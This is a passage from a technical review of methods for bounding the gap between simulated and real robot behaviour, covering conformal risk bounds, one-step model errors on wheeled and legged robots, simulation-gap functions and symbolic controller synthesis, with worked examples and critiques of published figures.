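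Cleaveland and colleagues tested their bound on a one-tenth-scale racing car and an underwater vehicle, both times with a more detailed simulator in place of reality. The car had to turn a corner in a hallway without touching the walls, using 21 lidar rays. They trained six neural-network controllers with an ideal lidar model and tested each with two harder ones. One dropped five random rays in each run, and the other was a neural network trained on real lidar readings. With the learned lidar model, the controllers' steering commands were much closer to those they gave on real lidar data.

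At level 0.9, with 50,000 runs each, all six controllers had negative risk with the ideal lidar and positive risk with the other two. The ranking also changed. Controller 1 went from the lowest VaR with the ideal lidar to the highest with the learned one, and the controller that ranked fifth with the ideal lidar was the best with the learned one. This is evidence against Cleaveland and colleagues' suggestion that the least risky controller in simulation is likely to be the least risky in reality. Their theory guarantees the ranking only if the simulated risks differ by at least 2Δ, and here they differed by far less.

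The researchers then used 5,000 paired runs and the risk measured with dropped rays to compute an upper bound on the risk with the learned lidar. The CVaR bounds ranged from 1.63 to 2.53, while the measured values ranged from 0.10 to 0.18. No controller's CVaR rose by as much as 0.05 when the lidar model was switched, and for two controllers it fell. One likely reason the bounds are so far above the measured values is that the distance between paired runs grows when one car is slightly ahead of the other in the hallway, even if it is no closer to a wall.

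The underwater vehicle had to follow a pipeline. If it left a set range of distances from the pipe, it had to return to that range within a time limit. The model was a partly linear approximation of a physics simulator. The simulator runs only in real time, so the 300 three-minute runs for each controller took 15 hours. The researchers named each of the four controllers after the safety range used in its training.

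| Controller | CVaR on the simple model | CVaR of distance | Bound | CVaR on the physics simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −7.03 | 20.07 | 13.04 | −4.37 |
| 15 | 2.31 | 40.75 | 43.05 | 13.12 |
| 30 | −5.27 | 26.74 | 21.47 | 8.78 |
| 50 | −7.37 | 23.58 | 16.21 | −5.49 |

The bound is positive for every controller, so it does not establish that any of them is safe, although controllers 10 and 50 were safe on the physics simulator. It still ranks those two ahead of the others. The simple model also ranked the controllers correctly by CVaR here, unlike in the racing-car experiment.

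Controller 30 shows why the choice of measure matters. Its VaR on the physics simulator was −6.03, so at least 90 per cent of runs met the requirement by a clear margin. The CVaR of 8.78 suggests that the remaining runs included some bad failures, though this figure is an upper confidence limit from only 300 runs.

Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in this approach. To estimate the distance, a team needs traces from the real system, and it could use the same traces to calculate the real risk directly. The bound saves work only if the team can reuse the distance for other formulas or derive it without running the real system.

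### Calibrating on the robustness gap

A team with one fixed formula can avoid most of the waste by applying the conformal rule to the robustness gap instead of the distance. The margin g is then the p-th smallest signed gap. With probability at least 1 − ε, the real robustness of a new run is at least its simulated robustness minus g.

This margin is never larger than the distance margin d from the same runs. At least p of the pairs have a distance of d or less, and the gap in each of those pairs is also d or less, so the pth smallest gap can't exceed d.

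For example, nine paired runs might give gaps of −0.4, −0.3, −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1 m, with the real robot straying by up to 0.4 m but mostly away from the crate. At ε = 0.1, the rule selects the largest of the nine values, so the distance margin is 0.4 m and the gap margin is 0.1 m. A plan with 0.3 m of simulated clearance fails with the distance margin but passes with the gap margin. If the real robot always did better than the simulation, g would be negative, and the engineer could accept plans that narrowly fail in simulation.

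As with SPEC, the drawback is that g applies to only one formula. A team that wants guarantees for several formulas at once also has to divide its allowance ε among them, while a single distance bound covers them all.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calibrates on this one-sided gap to monitor a system while it runs. A learned predictor replaces the simulator and extends the trace observed so far, and the gap is the predicted robustness minus the true robustness. The paper also gives a variant that bounds each predicate at each time separately and then combines the results. This bound is looser, but when a run is in danger of violating the specification, it shows which part of the formula is responsible.

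### When conditions change after calibration

The conformal rule requires calibration runs and later runs to come from the same distribution, but Zhao and colleagues assume only that the two distributions are close. One of their measures of closeness is the total variation distance τ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the gap is at most g with probability 1 − ε + τ in calibration, it is at most g with probability at least 1 − ε in use. They therefore take a higher value from their sorted list of calibration gaps than they would if the distributions were identical.

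The running example is an F-16 that must stay above 60 feet. The calibration traces have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet, which rises to 3.5 feet in the later traces. With 2,000 calibration traces and ε = 0.2, the ordinary rule takes the 1,601st smallest gap, while the corrected rule with τ = 0.142 takes the 1,885th. Over 50 repetitions, only the corrected rule reached the intended 80 per cent coverage.

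The correction gives a finite margin only if τ is smaller than ε. With τ = 0.142, no amount of data would produce a 95 per cent guarantee. The team also has to know τ, but Zhao and colleagues concede that in practice engineers often choose a value for it without knowing the true one.

The result also depends on which distributions the engineer compares. In the F-16 example, 0.142 is the shift in the robustness gap. Each trace has 106 independent noisy heights, and by a rough calculation the total variation distance between whole traces is about 0.7, which is too large for any finite margin at ε = 0.2. Even a tiny constant offset between simulated and real traces could raise that distance to 1. The method therefore works better for a modest change in how often different conditions occur than for a fault that affects every run.

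A case study from the following year, *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), describes how a running controller can use such a correction. A monitor predicts the next part of the trace, surrounds this prediction with a band widened to allow for the shift, and computes the lowest robustness of any trace within the band. If that value is negative, a safety override takes control.

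If the team knows how the conditions have changed, it can reweight its calibration runs instead of widening the margin for every possible shift. Suppose 80 per cent of those runs were on a dry floor and 20 per cent on a wet one, but the robot will spend half its time on each. Each dry run then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each wet run a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of this kind for classifying traces with STL formulas learned from data, not for verifying a controller.

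The weights are estimated from how densely calibration and deployment traces cluster around each example, and extreme values are then capped. The guarantee is exact for the true weights but only approximate for estimated ones. Reweighting also assumes that a wet floor affects the robot the same way it did during calibration, and it can't help if no calibration runs were on a wet floor.

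## Wheeled robots and a quadruped controlled from a simple model

A gap measured over whole runs applies only to the controller used in those runs, so a team that changes the controller usually has to repeat the measurement on the robot. Akella and colleagues instead measured how far a model's prediction is off after a single step, before they had settled on a controller. They added random errors of up to that size to the simulator and adjusted their controllers until simulated crashes were rare. The finished controllers then succeeded in every hardware run, both on a four-legged walking robot and on small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech's Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely.

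### Treating both robots as unicycles

The model for both robots is a unicycle, a point with a position (x, y) and a heading θ. It takes two commands, a forward speed v and a turning rate ω. After a time step Δt, its new state is

- x + Δt · v · cos θ,
- y + Δt · v · sin θ,
- θ + Δt · ω.

A quadruped also has joint angles and joint speeds, and its motors need far more detailed commands than a speed and a turning rate. Akella and colleagues connect the quadruped to the unicycle model with two maps. The state map keeps the robot's position and heading and discards everything else. The command map is the quadruped's existing walking controller, which converts a speed and a turning rate into motor commands. This controller runs 1,000 times a second and the model updates ten times a second, so each model step covers 100 controller steps. The wheeled robots accept unicycle commands directly.

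### Measuring one step

The researchers repeated the following procedure on each robot:

1. Pick a random position and drive the robot to within 0.1 m of it.
2. Record the robot's position and heading.
3. Pick a random speed and turning rate, and give them to both the robot and the model.
4. After one model step, measure the distance between the robot's new position and heading and the model's prediction.
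5. Hold the same command for about a second or more in total, so that the next measurement starts somewhere else.

Step 5 is meant to make the measurements nearly independent, as the sampling bound requires. The gap is the largest distance recorded.

For example, suppose the quadruped starts at (0, 0) with heading 0, and the command is 0.15 m/s straight ahead. The model predicts that after 0.1 seconds it will be at (0.015, 0), still with heading 0. If the robot is actually at (0.010, 0.003) with a heading of 0.02 radians, the errors are 0.005 m, 0.003 m and 0.02 radians. The distance between the predicted and actual states is the square root of 0.005² + 0.003² + 0.02², or about 0.021.

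| | Robotarium | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| Model step | 0.033 s | 0.1 s |
| Highest speed and turning rate | 0.2 m/s, π rad/s | 0.15 m/s, 0.3 rad/s |
| Measurements used for the gap | 600 | 100 |
| Share of new cases within the gap, at 95% confidence | 99.5% | 97% |
| Obstacles in each scenario | 10 fixed, 3 moving | 5 fixed |
| Successful hardware runs | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |

The researchers set the gap for the Robotarium at 0.198 using 600 measurements. To check it, they took 1,800 more and found that 0.198 was above the 99.5th percentile of all 2,400. At most 12 measurements can therefore have exceeded it, all of them among the later 1,800, so at most 0.7 per cent of the new data broke the bound. They did not do this check for the quadruped.

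Akella (2023) specifies in the doctoral thesis *Reliable Controller Synthesis* that the distance is Euclidean, so it combines metres and radians without rescaling. A wheeled robot can travel at most 6.6 mm in one step, so even at full speed in the wrong direction, its position would be only 13 mm off. Unless the tracking system misread the robot's position, nearly all of the 0.198 must be heading error, about 11 degrees.

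### Testing controllers in a noisier simulator

The simulator then becomes the unicycle model plus a random disturbance. At every step, it draws three numbers (two for position and one for heading) uniformly from a ball whose radius is the gap, and adds them to the predicted state. With high probability, the real robot's next state is one this simulator could have produced.

The researchers can't have followed that recipe literally on the Robotarium model. The ball would allow disturbances that move the simulated robot sideways or forwards by up to 0.198 m in 0.033 seconds, 30 times as far as it can drive in that time. The obstacles fill cells 0.4 m wide, and no controller limited to 0.2 m/s could steer between them under disturbances that large. The researchers almost certainly scaled the disturbance in the successful simulations in some way that neither the paper nor the thesis describes.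 Separate bounds for position and heading would avoid the problem.

The specification is first used at this stage. Each scenario has a random layout of obstacles, goals and starting position, with at least one clear path to a goal. A run scores −1 if the robot hits anything within 200 steps. Otherwise, its score is the distance it covered along the shortest clear path to a goal. A robot that stands still scores zero and counts as safe, so a non-negative score means that the robot avoided collisions but may not have reached a goal.

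The lowest score in N random scenarios gives a guarantee in the same way as the largest gap does. With 300 scenarios, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of new ones will score no lower. The paper gives N as 300 in a figure caption and 500 in the main text, and the thesis repeats both figures. The difference hardly matters, since 500 scenarios would only raise the 99 per cent to 99.4.

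The search for a controller is a more serious complication. The researchers went through at least ten sets of controllers for each robot before they found one that passed. A controller that crashes in just over 1 per cent of scenarios has a 4.9 per cent chance of completing 300 without a crash. If ten such controllers each face a fresh set of 300 scenarios, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent, or 6 per cent with sets of 500. The researchers settled this doubt by running each final controller in 20,000 simulated scenarios, where the guarantee also held.

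### One measurement for many tasks

Since the gap doesn't depend on obstacles or goals, the same 100 measurements on the quadruped can be used for any layout and any controller that uses the same commands. Direct testing would take much more work. To show a 99 per cent success rate at 95 per cent confidence, a team would need 299 full runs without a failure, each up to 20 seconds long, for every controller it tries.

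Eight months earlier, the same researchers had measured the gap through the specification instead. In *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) commanded a quadruped to walk at speeds between −0.2 and 0.3 m/s. The specification required it not to overshoot the target speed by more than a set amount in the first half-second, and to stay close to that speed for the next second. They defined the gap as the largest expected difference in robustness between simulator and robot, in either direction, and searched for it with Bayesian optimisation.

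In the laboratory this gap was 0.105. The simulated robot passed its worst test with a robustness of 0.014, so the real robot's expected robustness could be as low as 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091. The worst laboratory run failed with a robustness of −0.045, about half as far below zero as the bound allowed. The gap rose to 0.127 on a ramp of about 4 degrees, and the gaps on grass and sand were between these two values.

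These numbers are much easier to interpret than 0.198 because they are in the units of the requirement. But like SPEC, they apply to only one task, and both kinds of gap have to be measured again when the floor changes.

### From one step to two hundred

The 99.5 per cent guarantee covers one step, and a scenario lasts up to 200 steps. If errors at different steps were independent, the chance that at least one exceeds the gap could be as high as 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. For the quadruped, the corresponding figure is 99.8 per cent. Without independence, a violation rate of 0.5 per cent per step could mean that anywhere from 0.5 per cent of runs contain a violation, if the violations all fall in the same few runs, to all of them, if the violations are spread evenly.

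For a 99 per cent chance that no step in a 200-step run exceeds the gap, however the steps depend on one another, the probability of exceeding it at each step must be at most 0.01/200, or 0.00005. Meeting that limit would take about 59,900 measurements, compared with the 600 that the researchers used.

The 63 per cent is not a collision rate, because if the real error is slightly above 0.198 at one step, the controller can correct for it at the next, using the robot's actual position. Safety depends on whether errors build up faster than the controller removes them, which a one-step gap alone doesn't measure. A gap measured over whole traces includes this build-up, but is specific to one controller. Akella and colleagues use their simulator to determine how one-step errors combine, so the result depends on the pattern of errors that the simulator generates.

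Compton, Csomay-Shanklin, Ames and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Tube MPC*, directly predict the error over a longer horizon. Their robot hops on one leg, and their planning model is a point that moves at whatever velocity the planner chooses. A neural network predicts how far the robot will be from the plan at each of the next 50 steps, and the planner keeps that much distance from obstacles. On held-out data, at least 90 per cent of the predicted margins were large enough. The margins were also tighter when the network received a longer record of past errors. This suggests that successive errors are related, because past errors would not help predict the next one if they were independent. The training runs came from a simulator, so the margins do not account for differences between the simulated hopper and the real one.

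Another way to handle the horizon is to bound the probability of ever leaving the safe set. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, another project from Ames's group, do this for a humanoid robot. They record how the real robot responds to commands and train a network to generate random errors like the ones they observed. A safety layer then adjusts the commands so that the robot's expected clearance after each step is at least a fraction a of its present clearance. If the clearance starts at h₀, its variance at each step stays below σ², and it never falls short of its expected value by more than δ, then the chance of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most

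exp(aᴷh₀/δ) × (σ²K/λ)^(λ/δ²), where λ = aᴷh₀δ + σ²K.

For a robot that starts 1 m from an obstacle, with σ = 0.05 m, δ = 0.1 m and a = 0.95, the bound is 1.2 per cent for 10 steps but 35 per cent for 20. To bring the 20-step bound down to 1 per cent, the engineer has to raise a to 0.99, which forces the robot to approach the obstacle much more slowly. Unlike a one-step gap, the formula shows how the bound grows with the horizon. Yang and colleagues estimate σ from recorded data and the expected clearance from the network, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are.

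### Random errors and persistent ones

The simulated disturbances tend to be larger than the real errors. They are drawn uniformly from a three-dimensional ball whose radius is the gap, so about half of them exceed 79 per cent of the gap. The gap is the largest of hundreds of real errors, most of which are likely to be well below it. The pattern of the simulated disturbances is milder, though, because each one is independent of the last and they average out to zero.

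The same one-step gap of 1 mm can lead to very different errors over many steps. Suppose a robot drifts sideways by up to 1 mm per step. Without feedback, the typical error after 200 steps is 8 mm if the drift is uniformly random between −1 and 1 mm, but the error is 200 mm if the drift is always 1 mm to the left. A controller that removes a tenth of the accumulated error at each step reduces these errors to 1.3 mm and 10 mm.

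Real robots have persistent errors. When the quadruped failed its speed test in the laboratory, Akella and colleagues thought the likely reason was a battery losing charge, which weakens every step in the same direction. A slope has a similar effect. The uniform simulator could produce 200 errors in a row that all point left, but it practically never will, so a controller can pass 20,000 scenarios without being tested against a sustained push.

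No theorem in the paper connects the 99 per cent success rate under uniform disturbances to a success rate on hardware. The researchers write only that controllers which do well in the uncertain simulator "should likely" do well on the robot. The strict alternative is to require safety against every sequence of disturbances within the ball. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a review of planning and control under uncertainty, describes such worst-case methods as often too conservative and average-based methods as often too optimistic, and recommends measures such as CVaR as a compromise. But CVaR calculated from independent disturbances would still not account for a steady push. An easy improvement would be to draw one disturbance at the start of some simulated runs and hold it constant until the end.

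### Measuring where the robot will actually go

The gap is measured on robots that have just arrived at a random point and received a random command. The final controller produces a different mixture of states and commands. It slows down near obstacles, turns repeatedly in narrow spaces and may issue a new command at every step. If errors are larger in those conditions, the true violation rate could be well above 0.5 per cent, and taking more random measurements would not reveal this.

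A walking robot's position and heading also leave out much of what determines how it moves next, such as which feet are on the ground, so two measurements from the same position can differ. Yang and colleagues give their network a short history of states and commands to make up for such missing information, which they found greatly improved the predictions.

Another remedy is to measure the gap while the robot works. Akella's thesis describes doing this with a 2.46 kg drone attached to a weighted tether, flying close to the ground or in a side wind of up to 2 m/s. The model assumes the drone moves exactly as commanded. During the first circuit of the course, a program compares the model with the drone's real movement 50 times a second. It takes the largest error in each batch of 60, adds an allowance for variation between nearby positions, and fits a surface intended to lie above 95 per cent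 of the errors at each position. From the second circuit on, the controller counteracts disturbances of that size.

With less than a minute of data, the drone completed its circuits at least twice as fast, and five times as fast in the test near the ground. It had to come within 0.1 m of each waypoint before heading for the next, so better resistance to disturbances saved time. The experiment did not test collision avoidance. The formal guarantee weakens as the flight goes on. The theorem gives a probability of 95.4 per cent that one batch yields a valid value, but only 15 per cent that all of the first 40 batches do, which take 48 seconds.

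### What 40 and 10 successful runs support

On hardware, the wheeled robots completed all 40 of their random scenarios and the quadruped completed all 10 of its own. At 95 per cent confidence, these results support a success rate of at least 93 per cent for the wheeled robots and 74 per cent for the quadruped. A controller that failed one time in ten would complete 40 runs without failure about 1.5 per cent of the time, and 10 runs 35 per cent of the time. The hardware results are consistent with the 99 per cent success rate in simulation, but there were too few runs to confirm it, especially for the quadruped.

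These results are still good evidence that the method works in these settings. The researchers didn't tune the controllers on the robots, the layouts were random, and the wheeled robots had to avoid three moving obstacles as well as the fixed ones. The same three-variable model was good enough for both the wheeled robots and the quadruped, even though their bodies are very different.

However, Akella and colleagues could read each robot's true position and heading directly, so their gap measures errors in movement. Their experiments give no evidence about errors in perception, which caused the failures of the Webots car and the lidar-guided model car.

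The researchers also didn't report hardware runs of a controller tuned on the plain unicycle model, without any disturbance. Such a controller might also have completed all 40 Robotarium scenarios, since the robots are slow and correct their course 30 times a second. Running both controllers on the same layouts would show how much of the success was due to measuring the gap.

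## Gaps that vary with state and input

A single gap for the whole workspace makes a robot as cautious on level floor as on the one patch where its wheels slip. Both the constant one-step gap that Akella and colleagues measured and SPEC's uniform margin have this drawback. Bai, Mallik and colleagues (2019), in *Incremental Abstraction Computation for Symbolic Controller Synthesis in a Changing Environment*, warn that designing for the most pessimistic bound often produces a controller too restrictive to be useful.

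In one example, a vehicle crosses a building through two rooms and then either of two corridors. The disturbance is 0.01 in most places, 0.033 in one room and up to 0.07 in one of the corridors. This makes the rough corridor impassable, so the vehicle takes the calm one. If the designer had assumed 0.07 everywhere, a calm corridor no wider than the rough one would also have been impassable, leaving no route.

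### A bound for every state and input

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, replace the single number with a simulation-gap function γ(x,u). Let f(x,u) be the model's next state when it starts at x and receives input u, and let f̂(x,u) be the next state in a detailed simulator that stands in for reality. For each state variable i, the function must satisfy

|f̂ᵢ(x,u) − fᵢ(x,u)| ≤ γᵢ(x,u) for every x and u.

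Each variable has its own bound, so metres and radians are not combined. The designer then assumes that some disturbance no larger than γ(x,u) acts on the model at every step. A controller that works under every such disturbance also works in the simulator, because the simulator's next state is always one the controller was designed for. As with the constant gap, the same measurements can be used for any specification.

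### Estimating the bound from data

The simulator's equations are unknown, so Sangeerth and colleagues estimate the function from single steps:

1. Cover the state space with a grid fine enough that every state lies within a distance r of a grid point.
2. From each grid point, apply each allowed input for one step in both the model and the simulator, and record the difference.
3. Choose a formula with adjustable coefficients, such as a quadratic in the state variables.
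4. Find the coefficients that keep the formula at or above every recorded difference while making its largest value as small as possible. This is a convex optimisation problem, which a computer solves reliably.
5. Add a correction for the states between grid points.

The correction uses Lipschitz constants. Suppose the true gap changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance, and the fitted formula by at most L₂. Every state x is within r of a grid point, where the formula is at least as large as the true gap. Between x and that point, the true gap changes by at most L₁r and the formula by at most L₂r. The true gap at x is therefore at most the formula's value at x plus (L₁ + L₂)r.

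Sangeerth and colleagues call this a 100 per cent guarantee, in contrast to the sampled bounds of Akella and colleagues, which allow a small fraction of violations. But the guarantee depends on L₁, which they estimate from the same kind of data. If the gap changes sharply between two grid points, perhaps because a wheel starts to slip, the estimate of L₁ can be too low and the bound can fail.

They show the effect of the grid on a pendulum simulated in PyBullet, a physics simulator:

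| Grid distance r | Largest angle gap (rad) | Largest speed gap (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0110 | 0.0172 | 0.2028 |
| 0.0056 | 0.0076 | 0.0659 |
| 0.0022 | 0.0048 | 0.0555 |

The finest grid takes about 25 times as many samples as the coarsest and cuts the speed bound by almost three-quarters. Much of each bound comes from the correction rather than the measured difference. The paper gives the spacing r as 0.0022 for its pendulum study, but its printed functions match r = 0.0056. At r = 0.0056, the correction accounts for 0.041 of the 0.066 rad/s speed bound and most of the angle bound.

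The optimisation in step 4 also works against the method's purpose, because it minimises only the formula's largest value. That value can never be below the largest recorded difference, so a constant equal to that difference is always an optimal answer, and a formula with lower values where the model is accurate counts as no better. Some of the results are nearly constant, such as the pendulum's angle bound, which varies by only about 4 per cent over the whole state space. Minimising the formula's average value would fix this and keep the problem convex.

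### A neural network in place of the formula

A badly chosen formula can make the bound far too large. A quadratic, for example, can't follow a gap with a sharp local peak. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, use a neural network instead. Training penalises the network wherever its output falls below a recorded difference or rises above a ceiling, and the researchers search for the lowest ceiling that works. A further term limits how steeply the output can change, which the correction between grid points requires. The inputs no longer have to come from a finite list, but the grid then has to cover them as well.

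The test robot had Mecanum wheels, which let it drive sideways. For a step of 0.3 seconds, the networks' ceilings were 0.11 m along one axis and 0.08 m along the other. By the paper's formula, the correction adds about 0.20 m to each, so both totals are close to the 0.3 m the robot can travel along either axis in one step.

Most of that 0.20 m correction comes from the network rather than the robot. The researchers allowed the network a slope of up to 10, although they estimated the slope of the true gap at about 1. A network limited to roughly the true slope would need a correction of only 0.05 m. Like the earlier optimisation, the training target has the flaw that it does not penalise a constant output at the ceiling, so training does not require the network to follow the shape of the gap, although it can. Collecting the data and training the network took about a day and a half.

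### Symbolic control

All these studies use symbolic control to design controllers that allow for the gap. This method, which Ait Si and colleagues also use, divides the state space into cells. For each cell and input, the computer lists the cells the system could enter next. It then searches this finite map for a controller that meets the specification whichever of those cells the system enters.

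In a small example of the search, a rod tips away from upright, and its lean falls into one of seven cells numbered −3 to 3. At each step the cell number doubles, and the controller can then push the rod by up to two cells either way. The rod must never leave the seven cells.

Without any gap, doubling takes the rod from cell 3 to 6, and the strongest push brings it back only to 4, which is outside. The computer therefore removes cell 3, and cell −3 for the same reason. From cell 2, doubling gives 4 and a push of two returns the rod to 2. Cells −2 to 2 all have a suitable push, so another pass removes nothing and the search stops. The remaining set is called a fixed point because it no longer changes. It contains all the starting cells from which the controller can keep the rod safe for ever, and no others.

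Now suppose the rod may land one cell to either side of the predicted cell. From cell 2 it can land in cell 1, 2 or 3. The search has already removed cell 3, so it must also remove cell 2.

| Where the one-cell gap applies | Allowed starting cells |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | −2 to 2 |
| Everywhere | −1 to 1 |
| Only when the rod leans right (cells 1 to 3) | −2 to 1 |

With the gap on one side only, the controller keeps a starting cell that a uniform gap would have cost it.

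In a real problem each cell is a small box of states, so the possible next states spread over several cells even when the gap is zero. The computer widens this spread by the gap and treats every cell it might touch as a possible next cell. Overestimating the spread can remove cells from the approved starting set, but it can't add an unsafe one.

For a reach-avoid specification, the computer discards the unsafe cells and then works backwards from the target. It repeatedly adds any cell with an input that leads to the target or to cells already added, wherever in the predicted spread the system lands, until it finds no more. The finished controller only has to look up the system's current cell and apply an input listed for it. The condition that links the real system to the finite map is called a feedback refinement relation. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*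 (2015) proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring every controller in this way.

If the gap changes in one part of the building, only the cells in and around that part need new transitions. In their vehicle example, Bai and colleagues updated the map in 2 seconds after the disturbance rose in the room, and in half a second after it rose in the corridor. Recalculating the whole map took 6 seconds.

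### A pendulum and a TurtleBot in simulation

Sangeerth and colleagues tested the whole procedure on the pendulum and on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The pendulum had to keep its angle between 0 and 0.2 radians and its speed between −0.5 and 0.5 rad/s. A controller designed on the model alone kept the model within these limits but let the PyBullet pendulum leave them, while a controller that accounted for the gap kept the PyBullet pendulum inside.

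The two runs, however, began from different states. Including the gap shrank the region of allowed starting states, and the failing run started in the removed part. The researchers say that both controllers would have succeeded from a starting state in both regions. In this experiment, accounting for the gap therefore helped by ruling out bad starting states rather than by improving control from the same state. The paper plots the two regions but does not report their areas.

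The TurtleBot had to reach a target in a 10 m by 10 m area without touching the obstacles. Its model was the unicycle described earlier, which leaves out mass, friction and inertia, while the Gazebo simulator includes them. In Gazebo, the controller designed from the model alone drove the robot into an obstacle, but the one that also accounted for the gap reached the target.

These successes cannot depend on the paper's printed bounds, which are too large for any controller to overcome. At the highest permitted speed, the pendulum's angle changes by 0.0025 radians in each 0.005-second step. The printed bound allows an error of at least 0.0075 radians per step. If every error pushed the angle upwards, the pendulum would gain at least 0.005 radians per step and leave the 0.2-radian band within 40 steps, whatever the controller did. The region of allowed starting states should therefore be empty,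 but the paper shows a sizeable one.

The TurtleBot's numbers have the same problem. The printed bound allows a position error of about 0.063 m, but the robot can drive only 0.01 m in one step. The controllers must have been designed with other values or settings, and the paper omits those details for lack of space. The runs are encouraging tests of the idea, but they don't show that a controller designed from the printed guarantee would work.

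The printed bound on the pendulum's speed also drops below zero for angles near −0.2 radians, although a bound on an absolute difference can't be negative. This doesn't affect the pendulum study, because its requirement concerns only positive angles.

### When the simulator is random

The 2024 method assumes that the simulator always gives the same next state for the same state and input. Many detailed simulators deliberately add sensor noise and imperfect motors, so a single trial records only one of many possible outcomes. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, European Control Conference 2026) tests how this randomness affects the earlier TurtleBot controller. Of 1,000 Gazebo runs from one starting state, 44 ended in a collision.

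Their new version repeats each trial 1,000 times and averages the simulator's next states. It then bounds the difference between the model's prediction and the expected next state, the average over infinitely many trials. Chebyshev's inequality limits how far the measured average is likely to be from the expected value. For N independent trials whose variance is at most V,

probability that the average is off by more than δ ≤ V / (Nδ²).

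For the TurtleBot's position, the researchers take V = 0.007, about ten times their estimate, to be cautious. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 m, the probability is at most 0.0028. (The paper states δ = 0.01 m, which would give 0.07, but its printed probabilities and gaps match 0.05.) They then add δ to the measured difference before fitting the formula. They apply the inequality again for states between grid points, where the method compares two random quantities and doubles the variance. The allowances for all three state variables add up to 4.05 per cent, so the stated guarantee is 95.95 per cent. For the pendulum, it is 93.8 per cent.

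In 1,000 Gazebo runs from the same starting state as before, the new controller had no collisions. At 95 per cent confidence, this puts its collision rate from that state below 0.3 per cent, a clear improvement on 4.4 per cent. The larger position bound is a more likely explanation for the improvement than the theorem, which doesn't cover individual runs. The new bound is about 0.11 m per step, compared with 0.063 m, and a larger bound usually makes a controller keep further from obstacles.

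The average trajectory can be safe even when every run fails. If a robot in the middle of a corridor 0.4 m wide always lurches 0.3 m to the left or right, with equal probability, its expected position is still the middle, but it hits a wall every time. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the expected trajectory and leave guarantees for the true trajectory to future work.

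Even the claim about the expected trajectory doesn't follow from the theorem alone, because a bound on each step's average doesn't determine the average of the whole run. The theorem covers only one step from a known state. After that step, the real state is random and may lie outside the cells the controller was designed for, and the controller picks its next input based on that state.

The 95.95 per cent also applies to only one state and input at a time. The pendulum's grid has roughly 260,000 combinations of state and input, and the fitted formula relies on all of them. With a failure probability of up to about 1 per cent for each, some of the measured averages could well be off by more than δ. To cover the whole grid with Chebyshev's inequality, the researchers would have to divide the allowed failure probability by the number of combinations and multiply the number of trials by the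 same factor. Inequalities that assume the noise has thin tails would require far fewer trials.

An engineer who cares about individual runs could use the sampling methods described earlier to bound almost all of the single-step errors instead of their average. The controller could also allow for rare large errors separately. *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design* (Samuel, Mallik and colleagues, 2020) adds special transitions to the finite map for occasional spikes in the disturbance, and computes controllers that are as resilient to those spikes as possible. This avoids treating a rare spike as something that could happen at every step.

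### Comparing the gap with what a controller tolerates

A team that already has a symbolic controller can turn the question round and ask whether the measured gap is small enough for it. It can use the margins of Ait Si and colleagues, which give the controller's tolerance for each cell and input. What limits this tolerance depends on the task:

- For safety, the possible next states must stay inside the region of allowed starting states.
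- For reachability, they must land in cells from which the target is at least one step closer.
- For persistence (enter a set and stay there), they must land in cells closer to the set, or remain in the present group of cells if no closer group is within reach.
- For recurrence (keep returning to a set), they must respect every intermediate set that the search used.

This suggests a direct acceptance test that combines the two lines of work but appears in neither. A controller passes if, in every cell it uses, at least one of the inputs listed for that cell has a tolerance above the largest gap measured there. This guarantees safety because each step lands inside the region, where the same check applies, so the system never leaves. For reachability, each step brings the system closer to the target.

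Ait Si and colleagues use the same radius for every state variable, so the largest component of γ(x,u) has to be below the tolerance. Unless an engineer rescales the variables first, a large heading error will cause the test to fail even where only position matters.

Their first example is a point mass that moves along a line, with its position between 0 and 6 and its speed between −6 and 6. They compare their tolerance with an older one that had to keep the next states within the same cells as before. The largest tolerance anywhere on the grid, with five possible inputs, was:

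| Number of cells | Older tolerance | Specification-aware tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.118 | 0.899 |
| 3,200 | 0.056 | 0.975 |
| 6,400 | 0.056 | 1.35 |
| 12,800 | 0.031 | 1.5 |

Smaller cells reduce the tolerance under the older rule, but under the new one they describe the safe region more accurately and the tolerance grows. A disturbance above the tolerance pushed the mass out of the controller's region after two steps.

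The second example is a unicycle robot that must keep returning to one area of a 10 by 10 space while avoiding two obstacles. Its tolerance for disturbances ranged from 0 to 0.7 and averaged 0.079. Each step lasts a second and the top speed is 1, so an 8 per cent speed error at top speed would use up the average tolerance. A disturbance larger than the tolerance drove the robot into an obstacle.

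In both examples, the tolerance falls to zero in some places, where the test rejects any positive gap. The engineer can drop the failing cells but then has to rerun the search, because other cells may depend on them. Rerunning it amounts to designing the controller with the gap included, as Sangeerth and colleagues do. The acceptance test saves the most work when the gap changes often, because the team can compare each new measurement with a stored table of tolerances. The table also shows where the gap needs precise measurement, since a rough estimate is enough where the tolerance is large.

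A team can also choose a controller from the start for how much disturbance it tolerates. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a survey, describes a method that computes a controller for an STL specification together with the largest disturbance bound for which the controller still works.

### From simulators to hardware

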